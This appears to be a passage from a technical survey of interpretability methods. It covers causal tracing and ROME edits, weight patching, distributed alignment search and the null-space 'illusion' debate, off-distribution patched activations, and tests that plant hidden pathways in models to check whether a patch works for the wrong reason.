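In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing could predict the best layer to edit for each fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

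Layers with larger tracing effects did not generally have higher editing scores, although they should have if editing works best where the model stores a fact. The correlation between tracing effects and editing scores was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

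Those numbers probably overstate the mismatch, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found the mismatch with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where scores varied more. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

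They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Edits may also act through directions that the model doesn't normally use. In either case, inserting a fact at a layer doesn't show that the old fact was there.

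Causal tracing may still be useful for choosing a broad region to edit. Tracing results averaged over many facts pointed to layer 6 in GPT-J, where ROME scored 99%. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results in Gemma-2-2B and used them to choose layers 3 to 10 for its edits. Hase and colleagues' results count against using one fact's trace to choose the layer for editing that fact.

### Patching weights instead of activations

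An activation can be important because the component that produced it computed something new or because that component collected the results of earlier ones. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases using a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. They give both models the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, and let the base model compute as usual.

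The metric is the similarity between the model's residual stream and a direction that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. As in activation patching, the score is the share of a gap that the patch closes. In this case, the gap is the difference in similarity between the base and trained models.

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer in capital letters, activation patching picked out mostly attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching tended to pick out neurons in earlier layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests, as expected if they supply a signal that the heads pass on. Tracing backwards from the 20 highest-ranked heads recovered an average of about half of the neurons that weight patching had found.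 The average across all six instructions was 35%.

Weight patching locates only what training changed in the base model. If the base model already had most of the components for writing in capitals, the method would miss them and find whatever training added to activate them. Testing single neurons exactly is also slow. It took about 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model, while a gradient approximation took six seconds and agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons. In a 13-billion-parameter model, agreement fell to 49%.

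### How concentrated are the effects?

Localisation is most informative when a few components account for most of a behaviour, which depends partly on how the model was trained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on each link through which one token attends to another, while keeping prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible attention links and OLMo 0.44%.

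The researchers then ranked components by patching them individually and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. To continue a repeated string of letters, the ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse one needed nine.

The ordinary model spreads even simple copying across many heads, although nine can do it nearly as well. The figure of 61 may be too high, because ranking heads by noising them one at a time underrates redundant heads. The small circuit also comes from the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

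Other behaviours look more concentrated without retraining. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Pythia-1B eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model answered "cat". Liu then patched in attention outputs from prompts with better labels, trying all 560 three-layer combinations of the model's 16 layers. The average combination recovered 18.0% of the gap in the probability of "dog", and only 1.4% of combinations recovered more than 80%. The ten best combinations all included layer 7.

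Patching four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 recovered 87.6%, although the best head alone recovered only 16.7%. When Liu instead zeroed the heads that most directly promoted "cat" over "dog", the model still copied the label, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts fell. Patching a few heads was therefore enough to restore the right answer, even though the error did not depend on any one of them. The behaviour was less concentrated in Llama-3.2-1B, where patching the strongest layer recovered only 6.7% and Liu had to patch five of the 16 layers to recover 89%.

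## Can patching isolate one direction that carries a feature?

Subspace patching narrows a patch to chosen directions, so that it leaves out whatever else differs between the two runs. Let v be a direction of length 1, h the activation in the run that receives the patch, and h′ the activation in the run that supplies it. Then

patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

The two dot products measure how far each activation lies along v. The patch changes h's component along v to match that of h′ and leaves its perpendicular components unchanged. To patch a subspace with several dimensions, one makes the same change along each of a set of mutually perpendicular directions that span it. If a yes-or-no feature such as "the repeated name came first" lies along a single direction, patching along that direction should flip the feature and change nothing else, but the direction is hard to find.

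### How DAS learns a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed learning it by gradient descent. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a hypothesis about the intermediate steps of a computation. For indirect object identification (IOI), the hypothesis might be that the model works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then gives the other name. DAS then repeats four steps:

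1. Take two prompts, a base and a source. Calculate from the hypothesis what the answer to the base would be if the intermediate variable had its value from the source.
2. Rotate both activations with a matrix R, replace the first few rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure how far its output is from the calculated answer.
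4. Adjust R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

DAS needs a hypothesis that supplies the right answer for each pair of prompts, but it learns which direction to use. The researcher also has to choose the size of the subspace, although Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that too. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched output matches the hypothesis's answer.

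Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate results with an interchange accuracy of up to 100% on the training pairs, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. When they instead hypothesised that the network only passes along the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected by chance.

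A perfect score doesn't always show what a subspace represents. In BERT, an older language model, DAS found a subspace that scored 100% for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split that subspace into separate parts for the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace evidently represented the two words, not the relation the researchers had attributed to it. The same attempt to split the equality subspace did no better than chance.

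Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, DAS did no better than chance, but its accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16-number input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find a direction that produces the desired output even if training did not put it there.

### A network that copies a number

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can also happen in trained models. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It multiplies the input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1):

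y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant. It is zero for every input, but changing it would affect the output.

We now patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has equal components on the disconnected and dormant units and none on the third.

1. The two hidden states are h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5).
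2. Their readings along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Moving h along v by that amount adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

Patching the third unit also gives 5, so the outputs alone can't distinguish the two directions. The disconnected first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant second unit turns that difference into an effect on the output. Patching only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), patching only the second leaves (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 in both cases. No ordinary input produces (3, 2, 1), since the second unit is otherwise always zero, so this activation is off-distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this as a wider problem with interventions.

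### The same pattern in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, the IOI position signal passes from S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to Name Mover heads from layer 9 onwards. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in that MLP's neurons and in the residual stream after layer 8.

They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". The right answer to both is "Mary", but reversing the position signal should make the model avoid Mary and answer "John". They measured

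decrease = 1 − (LD patched / LD original)

where LD is the logit difference, as before. A decrease above 100% means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that DAS had not seen in training.

| What the patch replaced | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
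| Only the part of it that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that can't | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the Name Movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. If the logit difference starts at 3.5, a 46.7% decrease lowers the odds on "Mary" from about 33:1 to 6.5:1.

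This is possible because the MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the layer's output. They form the null space of its output matrix. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part inside the null space and a remainder of similar length outside it. The null-space part, which corresponds to the disconnected unit in the toy network, varied strongly with the order of the names. The remainder, which corresponds to the dormant unit, varied much less.

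They expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the stream. The stream entering the layer already contains the feature, so the neurons' activity varies with it, and some of that variation falls in the null space. The layer's output matrix can also write almost any vector to the stream, including the one that the later component reads. DAS can therefore add a null-space direction that varies with the feature to a direction that makes the layer write that vector. This doesn't depend on what the layer has learned. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

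This can happen in fewer ways in the residual stream. After layer 8, every direction in the stream can affect at least one later component, and everything that earlier layers write at that position must pass through it. Makelov and colleagues used the Name Movers' query weights to approximate the part of the stream that matters for the task. When they removed the component of the learned direction outside that part, most of the direction's effect remained.

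They had also used the gradient of the Name Movers' attention to calculate the direction that should shift attention most between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, where identical directions would score 1 and random ones about 0.03. The S-Inhibition heads also write to the learned direction. DAS therefore seems to have found the position signal in the stream, but confirming this required knowledge of the circuit.

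### What this implies for editing facts

The null space may also explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that tracing doesn't pick out. ROME, the editing method described earlier, changes an MLP layer's output matrix W by adding a matrix built from two vectors, a and b. For neuron activity x, the layer's output changes as follows:

edit: (b · x) a

patch from x′ along v: (v · x′ − v · x) Wv

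Both interventions measure the neurons' activity along one direction and add a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that activity. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits by subtracting (v · x)v from the neurons' activity, where v could have any length. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation behaved much like ROME. When they removed the null-space part of v, the approximation produced less than 0.1% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability.

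An edit can therefore work by creating a pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This is not a flaw in ROME, because an edit is meant to change the model.

The researchers also trained DAS directions to swap one fact for another, such as making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions usually swapped the fact, but patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect, and so did patching along the directions after removing their null-space part.

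### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions interpretability illusions. The developers of DAS rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the null-space test to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of x. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose effects through the second and third units cancel out. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit's direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

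The figure of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace that the remainder spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1 and brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction's remainder rescales to the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so the illusory direction also passes the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's 1.8. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the genuine direction in the toy network. The problem is less severe in GPT-2, whose MLP layer writes 768 numbers instead of one, but the null-space test still needs support from other evidence.

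Wu and colleagues argue that inputs will generally cause some variation in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a null-space part. They also argue that the toy network can be seen as copying x in two ways. In the example above, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4, so one can describe the network as computing x − x + x. On this description, the "illusory" direction is a real part of the computation that another part happens to cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer would give the illusory direction the role of the genuine one.

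Wu and colleagues also question the experiments in their reply. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, because GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the IOI sentences correctly and they had seen interchange accuracies of about 85% in a study of another model, Alpaca. They also distrust the logit-difference measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% scores about 50% without changing the model's answer.

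That example is less worrying here because GPT-2's original preference was strong. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often share a signal, so one component can matter even if patching it alone flips no answers. Still, a researcher who judged directions by interchange accuracy would have discarded the MLP direction, so the IOI experiment is weak evidence that DAS misleads people in practice.

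The criticism of the fact-swapping experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so DAS only had to learn to return the other prompt's answer. Geiger later co-authored the conference version of the paper, in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

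The two groups agree on most measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's neurons. Most of the signal seemed to enter through layer 8's attention heads. Their combined output gave 48%, although no single head gave more than 0%. Both groups also expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common and want researchers to test learned directions on examples outside the training set.

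Researchers still disagree about whether such a direction is part of how the model works. Makelov and colleagues think it is more likely that the MLP plays no role than that it contains two strong signals that almost exactly cancel. If the second explanation were generally right, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and so would a layer with random weights. But the team admits that it has no definition of the true explanation to check this against, and that it takes attention heads and MLP layers to be meaningful units. In the toy network, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so no measurement could decide between them. Later tests avoid this problem by building in a pathway whose role is known in advance.

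### How a part can exceed the whole

At both sites in GPT-2, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest would move the output in the opposite direction.

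Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output, which is the direction that the output responds to most. For one pair of prompts,

effect of the whole ≈ w · Δ

largest effect of one direction ≈ ½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|)

where |w| and |Δ| are lengths. The second quantity is larger unless w and Δ point the same way, and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between them. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the input changes nothing that the output responds to, so patching the whole activation has no effect. The halfway direction still has an effect of ½, because it joins a disconnected direction to a dormant one. In the toy network, where these formulas are exact, patching the whole hidden state raises the output from 1 to 5, while the best single direction would raise it to about 9.3.

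How close a learned direction's effect comes to this maximum depends on its training objective. The usual DAS objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the model's last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as swapping the entire prompt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction shifted the model's verdict on a film review three times as much as swapping the prompt did. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of swapping the prompt, the learned directions came close to that effect across fourteen models. At earlier layers, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most sites, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect.

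A larger learned effect is therefore not better evidence that DAS has isolated a feature. This also applies to the residual-stream direction in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues trained it with an objective that rewards larger effects, so the gap between 123.6% and 140.7% may reflect the objective more than the position signal. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is easy, but it can miss problems. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction and patching the whole hidden state both give an output of 5, so the comparison shows no excess effect.

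### Finding subspaces without optimising their effects

One way to avoid rewarding large effects is to choose subspaces without using the model's output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does this with neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). The method is based on the idea that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". A model can store a group of mutually exclusive features in superposition within one subspace, because only one of them is active at a time. It can keep different groups in perpendicular subspaces so that they can vary independently.

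NDM rotates a large set of activations with a matrix R and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour, then adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ over blocks, Σ over activations, of the distance to the nearest neighbour in that block

where N is the number of activations. To see why this could work, imagine a three-dimensional space in which every activation is the sum of one of three arrows in the horizontal plane and one of two vertical arrows. Seen within the horizontal plane, all the points lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. A division that mixes a horizontal axis with the vertical one would scatter them over a whole plane.

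Short distances roughly correspond to low entropy within the blocks. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so reducing the entropy within blocks also makes the blocks less dependent on one another. NDM starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two blocks if their mutual information, a measure of how dependent they are on each other, stays above a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on five pieces of information whose location in GPT-2 small was roughly known, including the previous token and the position of the repeated name in IOI. They patched one subspace at a time and used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. They considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

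| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| PCA (better of two versions) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The NDM score may be somewhat inflated because it comes from the settings that did best on these same tests, though Huang and Hahn also searched over settings for the sparse autoencoder clusters. Many of the subspaces were interpretable. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces in layer 4 represented the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text, and the topic (licences and permission).

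They also told Qwen2.5-1.5B that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the subject of the prize in the same prompt. The model repeated the false claim about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person raised this rate to 100%, apparently by removing the model's stored information about Planck. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the copying of the claim from the prompt.

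Huang and Hahn give three reasons why they think NDM avoids the problem Makelov and colleagues described. The main one is that NDM searches for independent subspaces rather than ones that maximise a patch's effect. In the toy network, the readings along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so each determines the other, and NDM should keep the two directions in the same subspace. If subspaces are independent, combining part of one activation with the rest of another also doesn't produce an off-distribution state. Their other reasons are that they patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and that they inspected what the subspaces represent.

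These are good reasons to expect fewer spurious effects, but Huang and Hahn did not test whether NDM would reject a direction known to be spurious, and its merging threshold allows some dependence to remain. NDM also can't currently isolate a single direction for a yes-or-no feature, such as which name came first, because it starts merging from blocks of at least 32 dimensions.

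## How can a patch that works for the wrong reason be detected?

A patch can produce the predicted answer through a computation that the model never performs on ordinary text. The dispute over the MLP direction in GPT-2 small was hard to settle partly because nobody knew for certain which computation was genuine. Researchers have since looked inside the network for signs that a patch is working this way, and have built test cases in which they know the right mechanism in advance.

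### Why patches produce unnatural activations

Patching part of an activation combines pieces of two activations, and possibly no input produces that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first activation and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

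The only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box whose sides are parallel to the patched axes, because a box already contains every combination of its coordinates. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, only changes the orientation the box must have. The proof shows that some pairs of activations will give an unnatural result, but not how many.

Grant and colleagues also tested three methods on Llama models: DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. All three produced activations that differed more from ordinary ones than ordinary activations differed from each other.

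This can be harmless, for example if the unnatural part lies in the next layer's null space. But an unnatural activation can also switch on a unit that ordinary inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "class A" if the three units add up to more than zero. The ordinary class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The ordinary class-B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate nothing. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class-B activations has these effects:

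| Class-B activation | After the patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both patches change the answer to class A. The top patch does so through unit 1, as an ordinary class-A input might. The bottom patch does so only through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates.

Grant and colleagues point out that the bottom patch stops working if we first move the patched activation to the nearest point between the ordinary class-A activations. But this check also rejects the top patch, because an average of ordinary activations need not behave like an ordinary activation. The check moves both patched activations to the class-A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as class A.

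A hidden unit can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts, so testing a patch in one context can miss its side effects in another. In an extension of the example, the patched activation gives the expected answer until another signal exceeds 0.75, when the network switches to a third class. On ordinary inputs, a signal below 1 never causes that switch.

### Keeping patches close to ordinary activations

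As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they calculate a target t by averaging ordinary activations in which the variables have the values that the patch should produce. If ĥ is the patched activation, the penalty is

½ |ĥ − t|² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

where cos is the cosine similarity. With a small weight on this penalty, DAS in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model produced more natural activations without losing interchange accuracy. In a small synthetic network, a version that applied only to the causal directions reduced the distance between patched and ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions learned this way also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

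But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and a small difference might still activate a hidden unit. Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

Some researchers check how far patched activations are from ordinary ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within the natural range. Patching one token position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next recovered −1.4%, although both patches moved the activations by similar amounts. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the effect, but the first patch could still have activated a specific hidden pathway.

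*reward-lens* flags a patch as harmful if it has a large effect and the patched activation has a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance measures how far a point lies from the average, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. The typical distance of ordinary data grows with the number of dimensions. For Gaussian activations in 768 dimensions it is about √768, or 28, so nearly every activation would exceed a threshold of 2 unless the distance were rescaled first.

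### Planting a pathway to find out

Testing such checks requires patches that are known to work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by adding hidden pathways to the models Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. In their agreement task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In their gender task, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

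Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP layer, x, along a direction u and computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and does not change the model's answers. If a patch pushes u · x above b, the unit activates and changes the logit difference.

Some pathways used new units, while others acted through one or 64 existing neurons. All of these were visible because individual neurons left their normal range. A version that was harder to detect acted through 128 existing neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

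Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including ordinary patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS. They then switched off the planted pathways. They counted a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the intended answer and the answer now flipped back.

Each detection method was scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a random wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a random genuine success. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

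On the gender task, distance from ordinary activations at the patched site was worse than guessing at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen measured distance both to the nearest ordinary activation and to a flat surface fitted to nearby ones, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 across the four models. An AUROC of 0.21 means that when a wrong-mechanism success is paired with a genuine one, the wrong-mechanism success is closer to ordinary activations about 79% of the time. On the agreement task, neither measure exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases, but not consistently.

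### Checking what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the layers after the patch:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its normal range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Run the patched model again, but clamp each of these neurons to its normal range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears.

Let LD be the logit difference in favour of the patched model's answer. The score is

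(LD patched − LD clamped) / typical LD on ordinary prompts

and negative scores count as zero. A patch that changes only directions the later layers ignore scores zero, however far it moves the activation.

For visible pathways, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 across both tasks and all four models. Clamping did worse when every neuron stayed within its normal range. Liu and Chen therefore tried another version, which first moved each layer's activity towards nearby ordinary activity and then clamped it. The gender-task results show how much this helped:

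| Model | Distance at the patched site, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Moving then clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The high scores for visible pathways partly result from how the cases were identified. Liu and Chen identified wrong-mechanism successes by switching off the new unit, and clamping that unit to its normal range of zero does nearly the same thing. They treat visible pathways as a sanity check and in-range cases as the real test, on which no detector worked reliably for Qwen2.5-7B's gender task.

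The scores can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations.

### DAS often finds the planted pathway

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible, planted pathways. On the gender task, 81–100% of its successes worked mostly through those pathways. A researcher who saw only the interchange accuracy would have attributed these successes to the model's own mechanism.

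The result depended heavily on the task and the pathway. The share was at most 7% for the agreement task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but it reached 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In-range pathways accounted for only 6–25% of successes on the gender task. DAS often finds a planted pathway when that pathway is easier to use than the natural mechanism.

Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 largest principal components or the direction that DAS had learned in the unmodified model. This version still succeeded on 8–26% of gender examples with visible pathways, and the planted pathways dominated in 76–100% of those successes. So finding a second direction that works after excluding the first is weak evidence of a second natural mechanism.

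In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers largely fixed ordinary DAS. The share of its successes on the gender task that were dominated by visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of examples. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes on the gender task still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

### What the test finds in unmodified models

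Planted pathways show that a patch can work for the wrong reason, but not how often this happens. Liu and Chen therefore applied their clamping test to the original models, counting a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than one typical logit difference. At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and standard DAS were suspicious in any model or task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS that excluded only the largest principal component had 2,232 successes, none of them suspicious.

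Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes were suspicious (49 of 154 when it excluded one principal component and 47 of 155 when it excluded four). Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of examples, so the suspicious cases were about 2% of all attempts. They all occurred at the final token, where ordinary patches produced none, and involved neurons leaving their normal range rather than silent neurons switching on. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway, and because clamping can itself trigger compensation in later layers.

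Standard patches on these tasks rarely seem to push individual neurons outside their normal range, but they might still rely on unnatural combinations of activations. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token position, so it would miss a pathway through other positions.

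### When several explanations fit

Even after an unnatural pathway is detected, more than one explanation may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

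The researchers first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself. They found 85 such circuits, and each allowed an average of about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. This is partly because a neuron's activation isn't naturally divided into 0 and 1. If a neuron takes four different values, one for each pair of inputs, the threshold between 0 and 1 can go in three places, and each makes the neuron a different gate.

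They then worked in the other direction, as DAS does, by choosing two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that implemented them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, with some for each algorithm. All the mappings used whole neurons, a special case of the linear subspaces that DAS searches, so restricting the search to linear maps would not have made the answer unique.

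The median number of explanations (labelled circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This might be a reason for optimism about language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can run the same exhaustive search on one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

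Testing more interventions can sometimes narrow the choice between circuits that reproduce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an OR gate whose inputs, A and B, both copy X. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output, and so does one containing only B. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, while the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Only the circuit containing both inputs passes every such test. Preferring the smallest circuit would not have helped, because A and B are interchangeable.

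Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations might all be good enough for predicting or controlling a model. The ambiguity matters more if the claim is that a network uses one algorithm instead of another.

### Why flexible maps can explain too much

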